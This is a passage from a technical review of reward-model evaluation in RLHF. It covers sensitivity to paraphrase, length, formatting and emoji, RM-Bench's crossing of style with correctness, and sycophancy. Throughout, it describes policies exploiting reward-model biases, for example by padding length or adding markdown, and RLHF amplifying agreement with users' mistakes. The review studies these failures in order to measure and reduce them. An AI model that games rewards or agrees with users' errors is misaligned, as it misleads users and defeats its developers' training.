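The model never saw edits of this kind in training, and Wu and colleagues present the result as generalization from paraphrases to other changes. The Chat Hard results complicate that explanation, because the drop under paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop under the other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty may have discouraged the model from fitting quirks in the training data in general, an effect that would depend little on the use of paraphrases.

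Wu and colleagues also trained a comparison model that treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating as the original. Its score on Chat Hard dropped by 12.9 points, which is between the drops for the other two models. So the extra examples account for part of the benefit, and the penalty accounts for the rest.

### Better outputs from a less accurate reward model

Wu and colleagues tested whether the repair improved a language model's outputs by optimizing the model against the standard and repaired reward models separately. They used best-of-64 sampling on about 3,000 prompts from each of two sets. They also fine-tuned the language model on the winners of best-of-64 sampling, a method called RAFT, and sampled one output per prompt. They did not run policy-gradient training. Two other language models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, judged which output was better.

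The repaired model's outputs won more often than the standard model's in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. Judge models tend to favour longer responses, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. On these pairs, the repaired model won 58%, 57% and 52% in the three settings with Llama as the judge, and 50%, 54% and 47% with Qwen. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so its standard error is 3 to 5 points, and none of the Qwen results differs clearly from 50%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the advantage remains after controlling for length. The Llama results give some support for this, but Llama also wrote the paraphrases used in training, so Qwen is the more independent judge.

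The standard model was more accurate on unedited pairs in all four RewardBench sections, so a developer who relied on that accuracy would have chosen it and got slightly worse outputs. In the stress test, which used edited pairs, the repaired model was more accurate in three of the four sections.

It is still a single comparison between two reward models that differ in more than robustness, since the repaired model had a different training objective and was trained on additional text. Robustness could plausibly have helped by reducing noise. Gao and colleagues attributed part of overoptimization to selection for random errors in the score, and a model that scores paraphrases alike should make fewer errors that depend on wording. But the penalty could have improved the scores in some other way that also reduced the accuracy drop. Wu and colleagues compared the repaired model only with the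 standard one and with the language model before alignment. Running the alignment experiment with the comparison model, which was trained on the same paraphrases without the penalty, would have helped to narrow down the cause.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) partially replicates the work of Wu and colleagues. Because the edited pairs had not been released, Srivastava's team rebuilt 23 of the edits from Wu and colleagues' paper and tested newly trained reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. A standard model's accuracy fell from 80.6% on RewardBench to 60.0% on the edited pairs. The team's own method, Crome, adds two kinds of training pair. In one, a language model has improved or damaged a single quality of a response, such as its factual accuracy. In the other, two responses appear with an unrelated question and count as a tie. Crome scored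 85.2% before the edits and 67.9% after, so improving robustness need not reduce accuracy on the original pairs.

The team also tried paraphrases as the tied pairs, but other kinds of ties did better on both benchmarks. They warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content and doesn't capture the variety of text that reward models are used on.

Crome also beat the standard model in best-of-N sampling, with GPT-4 as the judge. It won on 28% of prompts and lost on 14% at N = 4, and won on 45% and lost on 22% at N = 32. The gap widened only because ties became rarer. Among prompts with a winner, Crome won about 67% at both settings. If robustness protected against overoptimization, that share should grow with N. It did not, although N = 32 is still a mild search. Crome improved both accuracy and robustness, so its wins aren't evidence for one measure over the other.

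### Newer reward models

Later reward models still have this problem. Zang and colleagues tested 26 models with their own edits, and Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 set-ups, including the more recent Skywork-Reward-V2. For each task, Zhou and Li wrote four responses in different styles, and prompts that each called for one of the styles. They then phrased every prompt in three ways and checked whether the model ranked the four responses in the same order each time.

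The most consistent models kept the same order for only about 60% of prompts. The test is strict, since a swap between third and fourth place counts as a failure, but models with similar accuracy still differed widely in consistency. A Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and kept its order 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model asked to write out a full ranking, ranked 69.8% of pairs correctly but kept its order only 16% of the time. Zhou and Li did not test whether the more consistent models train better policies.

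Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, come closer to that question, in robotics. Their reward models take a written goal and footage of a robot attempting the task, and score its progress from 1 to 5. The team paraphrased the goal, kept the footage fixed, and discarded any paraphrase if at least one of three language models found a change in meaning. On a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators had flagged, which is a firmer check than Wu and colleagues made.

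The main measure is the share of attempts that a model scores as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and as a success (4 or 5) under another. When the paraphrase described the desired end state instead of the action, or the reverse, the share was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 9% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on robot data.

Jeung and colleagues then had 11 models each pick the best of 20 attempts at a task. Models with higher contradiction rates picked worse attempts, with a correlation of 0.88 between the contradiction rate and the progress lost. But the contradiction rate also had a correlation of −0.89 with plain pair accuracy. A calculation from the published figures puts the correlation between pair accuracy and the progress lost at about −0.81. With only 11 models, the difference between 0.88 and 0.81 is too small to show that the paraphrase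 test predicts the progress lost better than pair accuracy does.

They also tried a repair much like that of Wu and colleagues, penalizing the variance of the scores across paraphrases. For two paraphrases, that variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the scores, so the two penalties have the same form. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the contradiction rate fell from 20% to 6% on the hardest paraphrases, and the average error from 1.02 to 0.37 points. However, the starting figures are for the model before any training on robot data. The dedicated reward model of the same size reached 9% and 0.46, so training on the task itself probably accounts for most of the gain.

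## Length, formatting and subtle errors

The two responses in a preference pair usually differ in length and layout, and annotators pick the longer, more elaborate one somewhat more often than not. Reward models learn this tendency and often exaggerate it. This does the most harm when the more elaborate response contains an error, because the reward for style can outweigh the penalty for the error.

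### How length bias enters a reward model

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length bias in three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical forums, labelled by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs that a language model wrote when told to be more or less helpful. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and measured how closely its scores tracked length among eight responses to the same prompt.

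| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.72 looks out of proportion to a 55.7% imbalance in the labels. But the correlation measures how regularly the score follows length, and a small bonus can be very regular. Suppose a reward model could learn nothing except which response is longer. The Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest if it always gave the longer response a margin of

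$$\ln\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23.$$

That preference is weak, but it would decide every comparison. The real WebGPT model was only 6 points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response, so it had learned little that was useful beyond a preference for length.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward margin of each training pair across epochs. Most margins stayed near zero. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs with large positive margins, and the shorter one in pairs that the model got confidently wrong. They suggest that training is dominated by a small number of easy pairs in which the longer response happens to be the preferred one.

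One remedy is to drop pairs until the preferred response is longer exactly as often as it is shorter. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length but reduced accuracy to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. It worked better to add pairs in which a response to the right prompt is preferred to a response to some other prompt, which forces the model to use the content. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy.

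Longer answers often contain more information, so part of the correlation between length and reward may be legitimate. To measure how much of the reward gain in training came from length, Singhal and colleagues compared outputs of similar length from before and after PPO. On WebGPT, the average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the reward gain remained once length was held constant. On RLCD, 27% of the gain remained, and on Stack, 53% did.

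Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards outputs only for being close to a target length. A panel of language models preferred the resulting policy to the starting one in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model. The two policies' win rates were within a percentage point of each other on Stack and RLCD. The panel may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples on WebGPT gave longer outputs than the formula did (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of the time. They think the KL penalty led the policy to lengthen its answers with description instead of repetition.

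### Lists, bold text and emoji

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected responses in four datasets. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, GPT-4 generally more strongly. Length differed too. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In a different dataset judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239.

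Zhang and colleagues then removed a given feature from responses and had seven preference models compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs per feature, which keeps the standard error of each win rate to 3.5 percentage points or less. For five of these models, the table gives the share of pairs in which each chose the version with the feature.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
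| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases. Formatting was not one of them, and the preference for lists rose from 68.5% in FsfairX to 84.0% in OffsetBias. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, but they collected no human votes on these pairs. Some preference for lists may be correct, though it is hard to see why bold text should win 98% of the time regardless of content.

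They also measured how few examples it takes to create a bias. They removed every pair with a list from a dataset of 71,600 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest, and it chose lists 51% of the time. Then they added pairs in which the version with a list was preferred. About 100 such pairs raised the rate to 71.5%, and about 500 raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, about 500 pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

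These numbers probably overstate the danger in ordinary data. The added pairs were the model's only evidence about lists, so nothing contradicted them. A normal dataset has many pairs in which the response with a list loses, and 100 more pairs would change little.

### Do people share the preference?

Bharadwaj and colleagues supplied the missing human votes. Each of their double rewrites exaggerates one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. They tested four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges. The reward models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public preference dataset from the company Skywork.

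The reward models chose the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, however, the longer response was usually preferred. The results probably differ because natural long answers tend to contain more information, while these rewrites mostly added words. For jargon, the reward models chose the exaggerated version 47.5% of the time, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. A test that treated indifference, or 50%, as the ideal would have passed the reward models.

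The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, when only one response was structured as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The jargon imbalance is small, so the models seem to have amplified it, as they did with length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose a fix that adds new training pairs. They start from pairs in which neither response has the feature and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They then train the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, in which the original preferred response is labeled as better than the padded or jargon-filled one. The table gives the changes in percentage points for four of the features.

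| Feature | Change in how often the model chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The fix clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer response much less often, but their agreement with people barely rose. If all the changed choices went from the longer response to the shorter, about 9 of the 15 points matched the human majority and 6 went against it. Part of the problem is how little the human voters agreed. Based on the published agreement rate, only about one in six of the votes on length was unanimous, while three people choosing at random between two responses would all agree one time in four. People generally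 leaned towards shorter responses but agreed little about individual pairs, so no reward model could match the majority closely.

For lists, the models already chose the structured response about as often as people did, and the fix pushed them below that level because the new pairs always put the feature in the worse response, which trains the model to penalize the feature. Putting the feature in the preferred response equally often would train the model to ignore it.

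Average RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so preference accuracy did not reflect the original bias or its partial removal. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the repaired models, and they call RewardBench only a coarse measure of how useful a reward model is in practice.

### RM-Bench: crossing style with correctness

A reward model that favors long answers can still rank correct answers above longer wrong ones, provided that an error lowers the score more than the extra length raises it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that compares the two effects. Its opening example asks about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. One reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer 4.48 points. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding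 a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

The benchmark has sections on chat, maths, code and safety. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted an error into each answer, using a prompt with 23 worked examples. Human annotators checked that the original answers were correct and that the errors were real. For maths and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt, using known answers and unit tests to tell them apart. The safety section pairs a refusal with an answer. The refusal is right for harmful requests and wrong for harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

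GPT-4o naturally writes long answers in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold text. Liu and colleagues had it strip the markdown from each response to make a detailed plain version, and then summarize that version to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong responses, which gives nine comparisons. Here is an invented result for one reward model, with the percentage of prompts on which it scored the correct response higher:

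| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | 72 | 30 | 21 |
| **Correct: detailed** | 92 | 74 | 45 |
| **Correct: markdown** | 96 | 88 | 76 |

On the diagonal, both responses have the same style. Below it, the correct response is the more elaborate one, and above it the wrong response is. The three scores are averages over these regions:

$$\text{easy} = \frac{92+96+88}{3} = 92, \qquad \text{normal} = \frac{72+74+76}{3} = 74, \qquad \text{hard} = \frac{30+21+45}{3} = 32.$$

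On a benchmark with only the easy comparisons, this model would score 92%, and a developer would conclude that it detects errors well. Its score on the hard comparisons shows that it mostly ranks the wrong answer lower when that answer is also plainer in style.

A simple model makes the gap between the scores easier to interpret. Let $m$ be the reward margin when both responses have the same style, and let $b > 0$ be a fixed bonus for the more elaborate style. The reward model is right on a normal comparison if $m > 0$, on an easy one if $m > -b$, and on a hard one if $m > b$. Subtracting gives

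$$\text{easy} - \text{hard} = P(-b < m \le b),$$

which is the share of comparisons in which style outweighs content. In the example it is 60%. Real bonuses vary from prompt to prompt, and between length and markdown, so this is only an approximation.

The average of all nine cells, 66 here, does not reveal style bias, because a model with no style bias that scored 66 at every level would have the same average. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still reports RM-Bench results averaged over the three levels.

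### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models in 2024. These five show the range:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B classifier, Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

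The top two models' averages differ by 0.1 points, but their hard scores differ by 6.4, so choosing between them by average would miss a real difference in style bias. The last model, trained on Chatbot Arena users' votes, is barely better than guessing when the two responses match in style, so its scores depend almost entirely on style.

The overall scores also overstate how well the leading model detects subtle errors, because they include its safety average of 95.7, and telling a refusal from an answer doesn't require detecting such errors. In chat, the model scored 94.7 on easy, 80.0 on normal and 33.9 on hard, so by the formula above, style outweighed content in about 61% of comparisons. Its hard scores were 28.4 for maths and 30.7 for code.

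Nemotron, the largest model tested, scores correctness separately from verbosity, but this helps only if the model can find the mistake. Its correctness score separated right from wrong responses in the safety section, while in maths and code the correctness scores of right and wrong solutions largely overlapped.

RM-Bench's pairs are less controlled than the cat example suggests. The concise versions of that answer differ by a single word, but in the detailed versions only the correct answer gives the year 1935. In maths and code, the two solutions are separate attempts that may differ throughout. Summarizing a wrong answer could also remove the error. In the chat section, the wrong detailed responses average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so even the normal comparisons put a model biased toward longer answers at a disadvantage, and the normal chat score doesn't measure error detection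 alone.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturated and RM-Bench as an effective alternative. Researchers now also use RM-Bench to test ways of removing style bias. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on Skywork's 2024 preference data, starting from the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. It scored 87.6 on easy, 70.6 on normal and 42.4 on hard comparisons, much like the leading model of 2024. The weakness on hard comparisons comes from the data, and training a new model on the same data reproduces it.

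They then estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on the three levels of RM-Bench. Using these estimates, they reweighted the pairs to make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, then retrained it.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Reweighted by level | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 17.0 |
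| Reweighted by level and subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 29.4 |

With the first reweighting, the hard score rose by 14.2 points and the easy score fell by 14.0, while the normal score barely changed. The model became much less sensitive to style but no better at finding errors. This still helps training, since a policy would gain less by adding headings. However, RM-Bench guided the reweighting, so it was not an unseen test. On RewardBench 2, which was not used in the reweighting, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first reweighting and 4.3 with the second.

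An alternative method, SteerRM (2026), changes the reward model's internal features without retraining it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet report that its main version raised a different reward model's hard score by 10.3 points and lowered its easy score by 5.5. They call Skywork's second generation of reward models, trained on 26 million selected pairs, the state of the art in robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Skywork's approach needs far more data than the other two.

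RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) also tests for subtle errors. Its factuality section combines ordinary responses with responses from models told to make subtle factual mistakes, and the model being tested must pick the one accurate response out of four. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter classifier from 2024 did so 69.9% of the time, and its 2025 successor did so 84.6% of the time. The best score was 87.2%, from a 72-billion-parameter judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 75.5%.

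So reward models improved at this task within a year without getting larger. But the test doesn't vary style separately from accuracy, so a model may sometimes pick the right response because of its style. Malik and colleagues also labelled a response only when two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. If only one of them caught an error, the response would be left out of the test, and if both missed it, the response would be labelled accurate. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well reward models detect the errors that language models find hardest to catch.

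### The published link to trained policies

Liu and colleagues also asked whether RM-Bench scores predict how good a policy becomes. They used four 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu 2.5 project and the four policies the project had trained against them with PPO. Each reward model was trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset.

First, they compared each reward model's hard score in chat with its policy's results on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark that can adjust its ratings for length and markdown. Policies from reward models with higher hard scores lost less after this adjustment, which suggests that they relied less on style. But the trend depends heavily on one reward model, which had a hard score of 52.8, while the other three scored between 12.6 and 20.2.

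The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with the policies' results on maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. These p-values match a calculation with 12 data points, from four models on three kinds of task. Points from the same model aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.07 suggests. Even with 12 independent points, the difference between 0.55 and 0.21 could easily be due to chance. The researchers used the hard score for maths and safety but the normal score for code, arguing that code responses tend to share one style. The argument is reasonable, but this choice could have raised the correlation.

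*RM-Bench* describes the correlation as strong in its abstract and, more accurately, as moderate in its results section. Liu and colleagues add that it may not hold for other base models or training methods. They found a similar positive trend with best-of-N sampling on maths and code. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) later found that testing on style variants of a single response predicts overoptimization less well than testing on responses from many different models.

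### The direction of the bias differs between models

Most of the reward models above favour elaborate responses, but some do the opposite. SOLAR scored 69.4 on hard comparisons and 57.5 on easy ones, so it tends to prefer the plainer response. It is a language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers can still compute a reward for a response by measuring how much more probability the trained model assigns to it than the original model did.

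The training method alone can reverse the bias. Liu and colleagues tested a classifier and a DPO model trained on the same 60,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The classifier scored 69.2 on easy comparisons and 49.7 on hard ones, while the DPO model scored 53.6 and 69.6. Their normal scores were nearly the same, at 61.4 and 63.0, so they were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones but had opposite style biases. A correction that subtracts points for length or markdown would therefore help the classifier and make the DPO model worse.

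*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similar contrast between two widely used reward models. It is a software library for examining how reward models compute their scores, and it includes a small set of stress tests. Each test compares a neutral response with a version that has one feature added and reports the paired effect size of the change in score. A positive effect size means the model rewards the feature.

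| Feature | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to four times the length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confident wording | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Markdown formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |

Skywork's model appears to penalize confident wording and formatting, and ArmoRM appears to reward both, but the tests have too few pairs to confirm this. All four effects are large by the usual conventions. With two pairs, however, score changes of −0.010 and −0.005 give the same effect size, about −2.1, as changes of −1.0 and −0.5. The sign-flip test's one-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.25 with two pairs, because they allow only four combinations of signs, or lower than 0.125 with three. The library's test for repetition has a single pair, so the standard deviation is zero and the effect size comes out as infinite.

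Larger tests contradict the negative result for formatting in *reward-lens*. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the same Skywork model and three other reward models on 100 pairs, and the four chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time on average. The Skywork model must therefore have chosen the list in at least 58% of pairs, even if the other three always did. The earlier version of the model also strongly favoured the more elaborate response on RM-Bench. The *reward-lens* result probably reflects the two texts in its test more than any general penalty for markdown.

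The 200-pair tests by Zhang and colleagues give better evidence that models can differ in the direction of their bias. Skywork-Critic chose the response with emoji 97.3% of the time and FsfairX 15.0% of the time, a gap far too large to be chance. Nadaf describes the built-in tests as diagnostic, and recommends that users supply at least 30 pairs of their own for each feature and report confidence intervals. Thirty pairs would be enough to detect a preference as strong as Skywork-Critic's or FsfairX's, but not to distinguish a mild bias from none, because the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be about 9 percentage points.

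## Sycophantic phrasing

A reward model is sycophantic if it scores responses higher for agreeing with or flattering the user. Researchers usually test for this by adding a sentence to the prompt in which the user states an opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", while keeping the candidate responses unchanged. This is an invariance test because the user's opinion doesn't change the correct answer to a factual question.

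Agreement and warmth are different features. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. The reply "Many people believe this, and it's a sensible thing to ask, but no" is warm and correct. A test that looks for agreeable wording would flag that reply and miss "Yes, it does", which is curt but agrees with the user's mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately.

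Agreeing with the user is appropriate when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so they label the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on before they grade the reply. They applied this method to three human preference datasets. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

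Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A reward model could therefore learn to reward agreement from examples where it is mostly appropriate, and then also reward it when users are wrong.

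### Questions the reward model can already answer

A reward model may prefer a user's wrong answer because it cannot identify the right one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) designed their test in *One Bias After Another* to rule this out. They took multiple-choice questions from four collections covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and had five reward models score the answer options without any suggestion from the user. For each model, they kept only the questions on which the correct option scored highest. They then added a wrong or correct suggestion to the prompt and counted how often the model ranked the suggested answer first. An ideal model would do so for 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of correct ones.

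| Reward model | Ranked user's wrong answer first | Ranked user's correct answer first | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 85.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1, 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1, 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 26.4% |

Preference accuracy does not reliably predict these results. Allen AI's model scored 10 points higher than the smallest Skywork model on RewardBench 2 but followed wrong suggestions more often. The most accurate model ranked second in this test. Results also vary by subject. Allen AI's model followed 75.6% of wrong suggestions in maths but 26.5% in PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

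The DeBERTa model favored the user's suggested answer about 60% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The model probably couldn't reliably answer many of the questions. Choosing at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and the filter keeps those questions. The filter also selects a different set of questions for each model, so the comparison between models is approximate. Because every suggestion comes from the user, the test can't separate deference to the user from a preference for any answer mentioned in the prompt.

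### What a linear edit can remove

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove several biases without retraining. They edited each reward model's internal state $h$, the list of numbers that its final layer converts into a score. To find the direction that represents hedging, for example, the researchers average the states for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", subtract the average for direct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a vector $v$. They then delete the part of every state that lies along it:

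$$h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, the edit lowers the score by $(v\cdot h)(w\cdot v)$. The first factor measures how strongly the feature is present, and the second measures how much the model rewards it. The edit therefore removes the direction's entire contribution to the score, whether or not that contribution was deserved.

This works well for hedging. Before the edit, a hedge in the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a 2-point loss to a 4-point gain. The edit also reduced most length biases. It made some models less sensitive to the position of the correct answer in a list but barely changed others. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

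For agreement, the researchers used the difference between responses that accept the user's suggestion and those that reject it. The table shows the effect on questions from BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The last two columns, unlike the earlier table, cover cases where the model was wrong without a suggestion and the user then supplied the correct answer.

| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion: before | After edit | Accepted a correction: before | After edit |
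|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 8B | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1, 8B | 30.5% | 17.7% | 35.9% | 16.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 0.6B | 54.5% | 30.2% | 65.9% | 26.2% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1, 8B | 55.4% | 52.4% | 78.0% | 19.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 68.7% | 64.6% | 41.2% | 34.2% |

The edit made all five models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but it also made them less likely to accept a correct one. Allen AI's model lost most of its agreement with correct suggestions, while its agreement with wrong ones barely fell. On maths questions, it followed wrong suggestions more often after the edit (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

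Fein and colleagues conclude that length, uncertainty and position are simple biases and that sycophancy is a complex one. As further evidence, they trained linear classifiers on the reward models' internal states. The classifiers usually distinguished long answers from short ones and hedged answers from direct ones, but rarely did so after the researchers removed one direction from those states. Even before the removal, the classifiers did poorly at distinguishing agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one, scoring 0.49 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

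The boundary is less sharp than those labels suggest, since two of the models scored only about 0.65 for position, one of the "simple" biases. The sycophancy classifiers also had a harder task. Telling agreement from disagreement may well be easy, like telling long answers from short ones, but these classifiers had to identify whether the agreement was deserved. The models' states don't clearly mark that difference, and an edit that can't separate deserved from undeserved agreement has to remove both.

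Language models show a similar link between harmful and useful deference. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a claim to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from the trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Instructions not to defer to the user lowered both rates, even though they didn't mention other sources. Developers build reward models from language models, so the two kinds of deference may be hard to separate even before reward training begins.

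### When a static comparison misleads

A reward model can score sycophantic responses higher in a test and still reduce sycophancy when developers optimize against it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the model scored a sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. Yet when the researchers used it for best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses, the selected responses were less likely than ordinary ones to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

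The test compared unusual texts, pairing a sycophantic reply that ranked first among 4,096 samples with a short correction without an explanation. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, although on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

The effect also depended on the method of optimization. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems, the opposite of the best-of-N result. That training started from a different policy and used different prompts. To predict whether optimization will increase or reduce sycophancy, researchers need to know how the reward model scores the responses that a particular policy is likely to write.

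### The mean reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide a measure of this kind. They used prompts in which the user suggests an answer or challenges a previous one with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 128 responses. Half came from a language model with instructions to support the user's view, and half from the same model with instructions to put factual accuracy first. A reward model then scored all 128. The mean reward gap for prompt $x$ is

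$$\Delta(x) = \text{mean score of agreeing responses} - \text{mean score of correcting responses}.$$

The gap was positive for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for all three reward models in the study, although the largest, at 7 billion parameters, is more than ten times the size of the smallest. All three are older than the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested.

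Several things could make a gap positive without any sycophancy. The two sets of instructions produce different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might prefer the more encouraging tone of the agreeing responses. They didn't control for length or restrict the test to questions that the reward model can answer, so some positive gaps may reflect its inability to identify the correct answer. Agreement also isn't a factual error in about a fifth of the prompts they list, where the user suggests the correct answer, or in one other prompt, where the user guesses that the assistant's favourite colour is blue.

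### From the gap to the policy

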